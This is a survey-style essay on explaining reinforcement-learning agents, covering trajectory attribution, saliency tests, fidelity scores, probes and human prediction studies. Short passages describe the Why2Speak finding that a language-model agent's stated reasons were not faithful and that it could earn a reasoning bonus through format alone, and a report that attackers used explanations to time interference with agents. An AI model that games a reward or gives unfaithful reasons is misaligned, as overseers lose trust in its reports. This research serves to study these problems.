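| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | 0.394 | 0.197 |

The printed HalfCheetah scores omit the weights, while those for the other two robots include them. HalfCheetah's cluster 0 therefore appears to have the largest effect in the study, but its weighted score is below the highest scores for the other two robots (0.418 and 0.363).

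Removing cluster 0 made the copy faster and less economical. Recordings near the centre of the cluster show small, slow hops, which fits that result. But Rajapakse and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion, writing that the removal saved energy and reduced speed, and that the cluster was responsible for speed.

The removals test what a copy learns from the expert's runs, but they cannot show what the expert itself learned from, because those runs were recorded after its training ended. Rajapakse and colleagues use the full copy as a stand-in for the expert and acknowledge that the two sometimes differ. For a swimming robot with most weight on energy saving, the expert's return for distance was 26 per cent below the full copy's. Removing the most influential cluster lowered the copy's return by 28 per cent, so copying the expert changed the behaviour about as much as removing that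 cluster did. The paper reports only one training for each copy, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to retraining noise.

### When a description is enough

In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne defend summaries as a complement to methods that explain decisions. Someone choosing between two agents, or deciding when to take over from one, mainly needs to know how an agent will behave. Descriptions of behaviour can also expose faults. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report experiments and user studies in which their explanations of an agent's overall behaviour helped make it safer. If a summary shows the grid agent stepping into the lava, a developer can reject the agent without knowing which recordings were responsible.

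This defence holds if the runs come from the agent under review and the caption claims only that the agent behaves this way. It fits HIGHLIGHTS well, but it fits Rishav and colleagues' method less well because the behaviours come from the training recordings, which an offline agent may combine into routes that nobody recorded. Clifford and colleagues' collection includes runs from earlier stages of training, which may not represent the finished agent. A TREX summary describes the expert accurately to the extent that it shows the expert's own runs, but its scores describe the copies.

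The selection also has to cover the situations in which people will use the agent. *HIGHLIGHTS* is designed to favour important moments over common ones, so a viewer cannot judge from the clips how often a fault occurs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* warns that even the most informative training runs may reveal little about behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and proposes guiding the agent into more varied states to observe its behaviour there.

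The defence no longer applies once someone uses a description to decide which data to change. A developer who read that the move right at (1,1) was part of "falling into lava" might delete the lava run to make the agent safer. In the two-run data set, that would remove the only record of how to get from (1,1) to X, so the agent would no longer prefer the route to the goal.

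## Interventions on the trained agent

Once training is over, an agent's next action depends on what it observes and what it computes from the observation. Researchers can change either one and see whether the action changes. These experiments can test whether a submarine turned left because of an enemy on the left, or whether an agent was heading for a particular goal, but they cannot identify which recorded runs led to a decision.

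### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps, which mark the most influential parts of the screen. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated the marked areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from further games.

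Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what could refute a claim about "misunderstanding". They recommend a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise some pattern, which leads to some behaviour. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the game changes.

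Many saliency methods intervene by blurring or masking a patch of the screen, which creates an image the game itself could never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the game's internal state, using versions of several Atari games in ToyBox that allow this, and the game then rendered the new screen. They compared saliency maps before and after the change.

Atrey and colleagues first tested a popular explanation for the strong saliency around a gap in the bricks in Breakout, which is that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If that were right, saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways. It weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's sensitivity to the tunnel therefore depended on location, which counts against the agent having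 learned to recognise tunnels in general. The test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some places.

In Amidar, a game in which the player travels along passages while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the display at one number, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or filled it with random numbers. All four changes altered the reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, so the display did affect its play. Yet the display's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time as before, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

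The maps therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but they showed little about how the agent used it. The agent might have learned that a rising score is associated with success, or, because Amidar runs the same way every time, it might have memorised which move to make at each score.

Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues checked this in 1,000 frames. For three of the five enemies, they found no statistically detectable correlation between distance and saliency. The other two had weak correlations in opposite directions, 0.119 and −0.275. When they intervened to move the enemies, the −0.275 shrank to −0.028, and none of the five effects was distinguishable from zero.

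Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool for forming hypotheses, which then have to be tested. They also warn that repeated interventions are harder to interpret for agents with memory, because the effects of one intervention can carry over into the next.

*XRL-Bench*, by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, describes a computer-controlled fighter in a commercial game that attacked twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack only once. Their method scored how important each feature of the fighter's situation was to the decision. The highest-scoring feature was that the game had listed the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error and fixed it, and the fighters then learned the expert combination. The explanation led engineers to a cause they could change, although an unavailable skill is a fairly obvious reason for not using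 it sooner, and the fighters went through more training after the repair.

### Scoring explanations by altering what they call important

Testing claims one at a time is slow, so researchers often use fidelity scores instead. These scores are usually based on how erasure affects the agent's performance. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, researchers alter a fixed number of the features, time steps or data points marked as critical in an explanation, and a larger fall in performance counts as higher fidelity. Altering the parts marked as unimportant should have little effect.

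Xiong and colleagues use four such scores to compare methods that rank the features of an agent's current state, such as the speed and angle of a spacecraft. Two of the scores replace features with a reference value, usually zero, and record how often the agent still chooses the same action:

AIM(K) = share of states with the same action after masking the K most important features

AUM(K) = share of states with the same action after masking the K least important features

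The other two add a little random noise to the features and measure the change in the agent's output for the action in question:

PGI(K) = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on the K most important features

PGU(K) = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], with noise on the K least important features

Here x is the original state, x′ is the noisy one, f is the agent's output, and E is the average over many draws of the noise. Xiong and colleagues combine each score's results for different values of K into one number. A good explanation should have low AIM and PGU scores and high AUM and PGI scores.

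The scores can conflict completely. The next table shows two of the seven methods that Xiong and colleagues tested on a moon-landing task, with each method's ranks in brackets.

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 (1st) | 0.693 (1st) | 5.258 (5th) | 4.895 (5th) |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 (5th) | 0.472 (5th) | 6.179 (1st) | 3.755 (1st) |

In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, TabularSHAP again had the best masking scores. But adding noise to the features it ranked lowest changed the agent's output more than adding noise to those it ranked highest (0.522 against 0.452), so its ranking was wrong by that measure.

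Xiong and colleagues blame the noise-based scores, which they think lack a solid theoretical basis. This judgment also favours TabularSHAP, their own method. A simpler explanation is that the scores measure different things. Suppose a car brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away, and the nearest obstacle is 50 metres away. Adding a little noise to this distance changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes the car brake. Both results are correct, even though distance matters only in the second test.

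The comparison also slightly favored methods that can give features negative importance. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features once by signed value and once by absolute value, then kept the better result. Two of the seven methods give only positive values, so their two rankings were identical.

For time steps, researchers alter the agent's actions. *RICE* (2024) gives the rule that StateMask uses to find steps where a random action barely matters. In each state, its second network outputs 0 or 1:

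action taken = the agent's own action if the output is 0, a random action if it is 1

Training then minimizes

| η(π) − η(π̄) |

where η(π) is the agent's expected total reward and η(π̄) is its expected total reward with the random actions included. A network that never outputs 1 would satisfy this objective perfectly, so the method also needs some incentive to mask steps. To score the result, researchers can randomize the actions at the K steps that the explanation ranks as most critical:

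fidelity score = η(π) − η(π with random actions at those K steps)

Cheng and colleagues report that attackers have used such explanations to decide when to interfere with an agent. Interfering at only 10 per cent of its steps could reduce its reward substantially, and explanations with higher fidelity scores led to more effective attacks. This is good causal evidence that the chosen steps affect the outcome.

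However, random actions, like the forced actions in Clifford and colleagues' study, test the consequences of a choice, not the agent's reasons for it. An agent that had learned the same policy from different recordings would get the same scores.

Randomizing actions requires a simulator, which may not exist when the agent has learned from hospital records. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) works from recorded runs alone. One network learns to predict a run's return, and a second gives each state a number between 0 and 1 for how critical it seems. Training keeps the number of critical states small and also checks what return the predictor gives for the run without them. This intervention changes the return predictor's input, so it shows what the predictor relies on, which may differ from what the agent relied on. Cheng and colleagues add that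 the fidelity of such methods depends heavily on the quality of the recordings, and that the methods have trouble with states the recordings do not contain.

### When the altered input is unlike anything in training

The main objection to fidelity scores is that altering an input can produce one the model was never trained on. Suppose the grid agent receives its position as a row and a column, each counted from 1. To test whether the column matters, we set it to zero, which puts the agent in a cell that does not exist. Its table has only starting values there, so all four actions tie and the agent may well stop moving right. Setting the row to zero would have the same result. Both features would look important, even though any change in action would only reflect how the program breaks ties.

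A neural network gives some output for any input, so the problem is harder to notice. Offline agents are especially prone to it because their value estimates can be arbitrarily wrong away from the recorded data. Zero also does not always mean "missing"; in Cart Pole, a pole angle of zero means the pole is upright.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a remedy, which they tested on classifiers of images, text and time series. They start from two common scores:

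Fid⁺ = accuracy on the full input − accuracy without the important parts

Fid⁻ = accuracy on the full input − accuracy with only the important parts

A good explanation should have a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻. But a photograph with pixels blacked out no longer looks like a photograph, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are missing. Zheng and colleagues found that completely random explanations sometimes scored better on ordinary fidelity than explanations that matched the known answer.

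An earlier method, ROAR, removes the parts an explanation marks as important from both the test images and the training images, then trains a new model on what is left. The model is therefore tested on the kind of images it was trained on, but it can learn from the shapes of the holes. If an explanation always marks the outline of the object, for example, the model can still recognize a cat from the shape of the hole. ROAR also needs a new model for every explanation method it compares.

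F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a share β of the whole. Because the holes are random, they give nothing away. The test then removes a random selection of the important parts, and never more than the copy has seen missing. If the input has N parts and the explanation marks s of them, the share of marked parts removed is

α = min(α₀, βN/s)

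where α₀ is the share that the researchers would otherwise have chosen. For example, an explanation might mark 400 of 1,000 pixels. With α₀ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the test removes 100 of the marked pixels instead of 200.

To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods. A valid score should rank the noisier versions lower. The table shows how well four scores recovered this order on CIFAR-100 images when computed by removing important pixels. I reversed the signs so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the opposite. R-Fidelity removes random selections of pixels but does not fine-tune the model.

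| Score | Explanations from SmoothGrad Squared | Explanations from GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For GradCAM, ordinary fidelity and ROAR came close to ranking the noisiest explanations best. Only F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. When the scores were instead computed by keeping only the important pixels, all four gave the correct order.

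This check shows that F-Fidelity can distinguish a damaged explanation from an undamaged one, but not that the undamaged one was faithful. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the one the explanation describes, and it may rely on other features.

Agents bring a further complication because, unlike a classifier's answers, their actions affect the inputs they receive next. One could adapt F-Fidelity to an offline agent by training a copy to repeat the agent's actions when parts of the recorded observations are missing. Before using the copy, researchers would need to confirm that it still agrees with the original on complete observations.

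### Fidelity scores on a model with known reasons

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four fidelity measures on decision trees. These trees reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the brightness of single pixels, so the pixels a tree checks are the correct explanation of its prediction.

The trees were trained to predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses an image contained. One tree was trained on images with plain black backgrounds and another on images with textured backgrounds, where blanking out pixels is more likely to produce an image unlike the training images. The table gives average results on 2,000 test images from each collection.

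| Measure | Perfect result | Plain background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

None of the measures reliably identified the correct explanations. Their scores also varied widely from image to image. On plain backgrounds, Infidelity ranged from 0, a perfect result, to 481. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these measures are too unreliable for real use.

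The explanations may not have been quite as perfect as the test assumes. The choice of pixels is exact, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted each pixel by an impurity criterion, which reflects how well splitting on that pixel sorted the training images. The two faithfulness measures compare this weight with how much the prediction changes when the pixel is altered, and these need not match. Region Perturbation measures how the output changes as regions are altered, and a correct explanation need not produce a value of exactly 1.

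The contrast between the two backgrounds is harder to dismiss, because the method for extracting explanations was the same and three of the four measures still became much worse on textured images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that all four did, but Region Perturbation rose slightly. A low fidelity score can therefore reflect the images as much as the explanation.

### Information an agent holds but does not use

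Researchers can also examine the agent's internal activity, often with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that fact, but the agent may not use it.

In the grid agent's table, the highest value in a cell along the best route is 1 when the goal is one step away, 0.8 at two steps and 0.62 at three. A probe could therefore read the distance to the goal from the highest value. Subtracting 0.18 from all four values at (1,1) lowers the highest from 0.8 to 0.62, so the probe's output changes from two steps to three. The agent still moves right, because the value for that action is still the highest. The table contains the distance, but the agent's choice at (1,1) depends only on which value is highest.

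Decision transformers raise the same issue, because their *attention heads* assign weights to the earlier steps of a run, and these weights look like an explanation. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) extracts the weights from a variant of the model as it acts. Several heads linked the attack action to a state in which the agent attacked, which the paper interprets as influence. But the weights show only what a head draws on, and later parts of the network may not use its output.

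*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes observing a transformer's attention from causally testing it by changing a head and measuring the effect on behaviour. With a decision transformer, researchers could switch off a head, or replace an earlier step with one from another recording, and see whether the action changes. The altered sequence would have to resemble the training data, or the objection to fidelity scores would apply too. Work of this kind on physical agents is still fairly rare, according to *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025).

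### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to find out whether an agent plans. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, but its recurrent network performs three rounds of computation before every move.

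Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. Nobody can know the correct answers until the game is over, so a probe that finds them earlier must be picking up information about the future.

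The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The probe multiplies these numbers, g, by a learned list of weights for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest total:

score for answer k = wₖ · g

With only 160 weights, the probe is too simple to compute a solution by itself, and similar probes that Bush and colleagues trained on the board alone did far worse. When they displayed the probe's predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Making the agent wait for five moves at the start gave it 15 extra rounds of computation and made the predictions more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

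All of this could be true of an agent that never used the information. Bush and colleagues therefore changed it. They added the probe's weights for an answer to the network's numbers for a square,

g′ = g + wₖ

which pushes the network towards representing that answer. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction it required. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In half of the 400 levels, the choice was between two routes for the agent, and in the other half, between two routes for a box. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

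| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often for the agent's route, and their success varied greatly between the five sets that Bush and colleagues tried. With only two routes available, anything that deters the agent from the short one may send it along the long one, so the probe weights must be compared with random ones. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe weights worked in about 81 per cent of levels and the random weights in 4 per cent.

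The probe's predictions also changed after the interventions. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent formed a new plan along the long route, so the interventions seem to have redirected its planning instead of merely blocking a move. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the representations found with the probes.

The experiment shows what outcome an agent is heading for, which a table of values leaves implicit. It does not identify the training experience that gave the agent this ability. Bush and colleagues decided against Deshmukh and colleagues' trajectory method, among others, because these methods do not examine the model's internals. The Sokoban agent also learned by playing, over 250 million steps, and an offline agent might not develop the same kind of plan.

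### Reasons that an agent states

Training can make the reasons stated by a language-model agent look better without making them faithful. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. Each conversation in their data has one correct reason for speaking, out of five possible reasons such as correcting a factual error. The model's stated reason matched the correct one in 37.8 per cent of cases before reinforcement learning, 42.5 per cent after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, and 47.4 per cent when the reward also included a bonus for decisions that changed if the model's reasoning was cut short.

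The correct reason is a fact about the conversation, so a closer match to it does not show that the reason influenced the model. Mendi and Bent used probes to compare the stated reason with the model's internal activity. Agreement was high once the model had written its reasoning, but by then the probes may have been detecting only the text itself. Most of that agreement was absent before the reasoning began.

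Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format. Compared with the filler, the content of the reasoning still had a modest, statistically reliable effect. The bonus did not increase this effect, probably because the model could earn the bonus by depending on the format alone.

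### Tracing an action to earlier steps of the same run

Language-model agents often work through long sequences of instructions, tool calls and results, any of which might explain a later action. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 such sequences and, in each, labelled the earlier step mainly responsible for a chosen action. These actions include completed tasks, harmful acts and refusals.

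They tested two ways of finding the responsible step, both based on the probability p that the model gives to its action y. The *incremental* score adds the steps c₁, c₂ and so on in order, and measures how much each one raises the probability:

log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The *leave-one-out* score removes a single step from the full history:

[ log p(y | all steps) − log p(y | all steps except cᵢ) ] / length of y

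The incremental score ranked the labelled step first in 36.9 per cent of runs, and the leave-one-out score did so in 53.7 per cent. The leave-one-out score was right in 92 per cent of runs when the labelled step came immediately before the action, but in only 30 per cent when other steps lay between them. These last two percentages combine the figures that Chen and colleagues give for the three kinds of action.

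For completed tasks, that second figure was 12 per cent. The labelled step in these tasks is often the user's request, which the agent's notes and tool calls may have repeated by the time it acts. Removing the request then changes little, just as removing the direct run changed nothing in the three-run data set. The incremental score, which registers the request when it first appears, was right in 47 per cent of the same cases.

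The labels are judgments that Chen and colleagues made with the help of a language model, and they acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. When a score disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. Rerunning the agent without the disputed step would show whether it still takes the same action, which can't be determined from the label or a change in probability.

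## Studies with people and tests of prediction

Deshmukh and colleagues tested trajectory attribution by asking people which recorded runs explained the grid agent's moves, and two other groups repeated the test. Studies of other kinds of explanation used a harder test, in which people had to predict what an agent would do or work out why it had failed.

### Choosing the run that explains a move

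Deshmukh and colleagues recruited ten people who fully understood the grid task and showed them an action, such as the move right at (1,1), with four trajectories. The method had attributed the action to two of them, the third was random, and the fourth came from a different cluster. In the first task, participants chose the trajectory that best explained the action. In the second, they marked every trajectory they considered relevant.

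Over three rounds of the first task, people chose an attributed trajectory 70 per cent of the time. In the second task, an average of nine of the ten people marked one of the attributed trajectories, but they marked the other about as often as a random one.

Two of the four options were attributed, so guessing would produce a match 50 per cent of the time. If the 30 answers were independent, guessing would produce 21 or more matches only about 2 per cent of the time. But the answers may not be independent, because the participants all looked at the same few pictures. If everyone prefers a run that passes through the agent's cell, for example, the result of each round depends on whether the attributed pair includes that run, and a random pair would include it half the time. Three rounds would then give only three independent results, however many people took part.

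The study measures plausibility. Participants could judge which run looked like a good reason to move right, but they could not judge which runs the agent's values depended on. If shown the three-run data set, most people would probably choose the direct run, which the agent did not need.

Deshmukh and colleagues treat their attributions as the "actual factors" behind the agent's decisions, so they can count any outcome in the method's favour. They describe the 70 per cent as good alignment between human knowledge and those factors. They say participants failed to identify the factors in the other 30 per cent, and conclude that people need attribution tools. They could have interpreted full agreement as perfect alignment, and no agreement as a sign that the method finds factors nobody could see unaided. They interpret the unpopular trajectory as a real factor that people may overlook, but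 it may have had no effect on the agent. Retraining the agent without that trajectory, and again without the random one, would have tested this more directly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people and found agreement of about 72.5 and 63 per cent. They did not consider this enough to confirm that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. A larger group gives a more precise estimate of what people find convincing, but no more evidence that the attributions are right.

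Feng and colleagues extended the study beyond the grid and found that people had more difficulty interpreting the explanations in more complex environments. This does not make the explanations less faithful, but people are probably also less able to notice a wrong one there, because they have less knowledge of their own to compare it with.

### Predicting the next action

Predictions of an agent's actions can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion, by checking whether the agent takes the predicted action. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used this test with an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They drew a graph by hand to show which quantities in the game affect which others, and a program estimated the size of each effect from the agent's experience. If someone asked why the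 agent had not built barracks, the program produced the explanation that a supply depot was more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The study had 120 participants in four groups of 30. One group saw only videos of the game, and another also saw explanations that named the quantities an action was likely to increase. The third group saw a short version of the causal explanations, and the fourth saw a detailed version. After five clips, everyone predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

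| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Short causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The short causal explanation beat no explanation by 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 4.3. The detailed version's advantage was not statistically significant. Hardly anyone answered "I don't know", so the scores correspond to about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with the short explanation and a little over four with no explanation. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips where they had to combine explanations they had seen separately.

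These explanations came from a graph supplied by the researchers and learned equations describing how actions change the game, not from examining the agent's policy. The "goal" is whatever comes just before the reward in the graph. A simple rule based on the equations predicted the StarCraft agent's actions about 95 per cent of the time, but was right only 57 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot. The human result therefore shows that the causal account fitted this agent's behaviour well enough to be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the agent built supply depots for the reason given.

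Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built their own strategy game, in which the agent had to attack one of four areas at each decision. The 124 participants had no background in AI. One group saw saliency maps, one saw *reward bars*, one saw both and one saw neither. Reward bars divide an action's value by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

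Here c is one of six types, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. The bars show whether an attack has a high value because it would destroy an enemy or because it would avoid harming a friendly one.

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. Afterwards they described in their own words how the agent worked. The group given both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given neither (p = 0.005), and the difference accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in these two groups' scores. The groups given only one explanation did not score significantly higher than the group given neither.

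However, no group did better than guessing when predicting the agent's counter-intuitive actions. At one decision, 77 per cent of participants failed to predict that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend. Many expected it to attack an enemy tank, either because the tank was weak or because it threatened an ally.

At three other decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with neither used simple rules, such as "the agent attacks the weakest enemy", which sometimes gave the right answer. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right.

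An average over all 14 decisions would hide these differences. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group's predictions became more accurate over the session, even where final descriptions were better.

### Known goals and planted faults

A person can predict an agent's actions from its habits without knowing its goal. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) therefore trained three Pacman agents with different rewards, so that they knew which object should matter most to each agent. One earned most from eating ghosts that had turned blue, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one received a small reward for every step it survived.

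The explanations were *counterfactual images*, slightly altered versions of the screen meant to make the agent choose a different action. If Pacman avoids the shortest route to a pill, an image without the nearby ghost can show whether the ghost was the reason. A neural network produced the images by learning to turn screens on which the agent takes one action into screens on which it takes another.

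All participants saw five important moments from each agent's play, selected by the HIGHLIGHTS method. The control group saw only those, while the other groups also saw counterfactual images from either the new method or an older one. All participants then chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, for up to three points in total.

| Group | People | Average score out of 3 | Images that produced the intended action |
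|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual images | 30 | 0.80 | – |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 | 20–28% |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 | 46–59% |

The new method's advantage over the control group has an effect size of 0.477. If we pair every person who saw the new images with every person in the control group, the share of pairs in which the first person did better is 48 percentage points larger than the share in which they did worse. Part of this gap may arise because Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the counterfactual images, a rule that could not remove anyone from the control group.

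The last column comes from separate computer tests on many more screens, in which at least 72 per cent of the older method's images failed to make the agent take the intended action. Huber and colleagues had expected such images to mislead people, but the people who saw them scored higher than the control group, though the difference is borderline. The images may still have drawn attention to the right objects. A viewer can learn from a false counterfactual that ghosts matter to the agent, but be misled about what the agent would do if a ghost moved.

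Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested how well people could diagnose an agent's failures. The agents made coffee from odd ingredients in a small game world. Each had trained in a world that never changed, so it failed when the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. The 70 participants watched four such failures and identified the cause of each by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16.

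Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. The images came from a network that the researchers had trained alongside the agent to predict the previous state from the current one.

| Planted fault | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
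|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The odds of a correct diagnosis were 5.12 times as high with the generated images. The researchers had planted each fault, so they could score the answers without relying on anyone's opinion. But the control group never saw the environment as it was during training. The generated images probably looked much like it, since the agent and the network had learned from the same unchanging scene. A screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped people notice a missing object just as much, but the study did not test this.

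### Satisfaction and trust

These three studies also measured whether people liked the explanations and trusted the agents. Huber and colleagues measured trust indirectly, by asking people which agent they would choose to earn more points or survive longer.

| Study | People's performance with explanations | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Better predictions | Higher on some ratings | No significant difference |
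| Huber and colleagues | Better understanding | No higher than without explanations | No better choice of agent |
| Singh and colleagues | Better diagnosis | Higher | Higher |

In the Pacman study, the control group, which received no explanation, understood the agents least but was the most satisfied. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the group shown the older images, and the new images were rated no higher than either. Judging by satisfaction alone would therefore have favored giving no explanation. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

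People were also poor judges of their own understanding in the StarCraft study. Those who saw the short causal explanations made better predictions but did not rate their understanding significantly higher.

Singh and colleagues found improvements in both performance and opinion, and participants with explanations also reported less mental effort. Their trust rose too, even though they had just watched the agents struggle with all four tasks. Some may have been rating the error reports rather than the agents, since one of the trust statements refers to "the tool". If they were rating the agents, the explanations increased trust in agents that could not cope with a moved object.

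### Turning an explanation into predictions

Computers can run many more of these tests than people can. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that automates them for explanations written by language models. It uses Crafter, the open-world survival game that Singh and colleagues adapted, and three agents with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Its 41 questions include why an agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword and what would make it sleep.

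To score an answer, a second language model reads it and derives five predictions. Each one consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state and the action that the agent should then take. If an agent supposedly made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, one test might remove the iron and predict a different action. The program makes the change and runs the agent:

faithfulness score = correct predictions / 5

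The second model chooses the tests, but the agent's actual behaviour determines the results.

Kim and colleagues also propose a system for writing better explanations. It drafts an answer, divides it into claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the agent in altered states. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. The next table compares the system with other approaches.

| How the explanation was produced | Faithfulness | Fluency |
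|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

A language model made the tools' output much easier to read but no more accurate. Asking the model to reconsider its draft did not help either. When Kim and colleagues scored the versions of each draft together, versions whose claims had been tested scored 0.22 higher than those given a general review (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

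The system has an advantage in this benchmark because it checks its claims much as the benchmark scores them. Kim and colleagues did not give the other approaches as many runs of the agent without testing specific claims, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may also face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. The score of 0.46 is useful for comparing methods, but it does not mean 46 per cent of the statements were true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not checked whether the better-scoring explanations help people.

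Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for insight into a model. One test used three familiar datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending, to measure whether an explanation predicted the direction in which a change to the input would move a model's output. Guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the model it was explaining scored 0.74, higher than every other method, including the one that tested its claims (0.70). It could presumably work out from prior knowledge that higher glucose means a higher risk of diabetes.

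Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each collection and retrained the models. The uninformed language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while the claim-testing system's score stayed about the same (0.71).

### What a correct prediction leaves open

A false account can make correct predictions wherever it agrees with the true one. On the grid, "the agent always moves right" and "the agent takes the shortest route to the goal" both predict the moves from (1,1) to X and from X to the goal. Placing the agent in a cell to the right of the goal would distinguish them.

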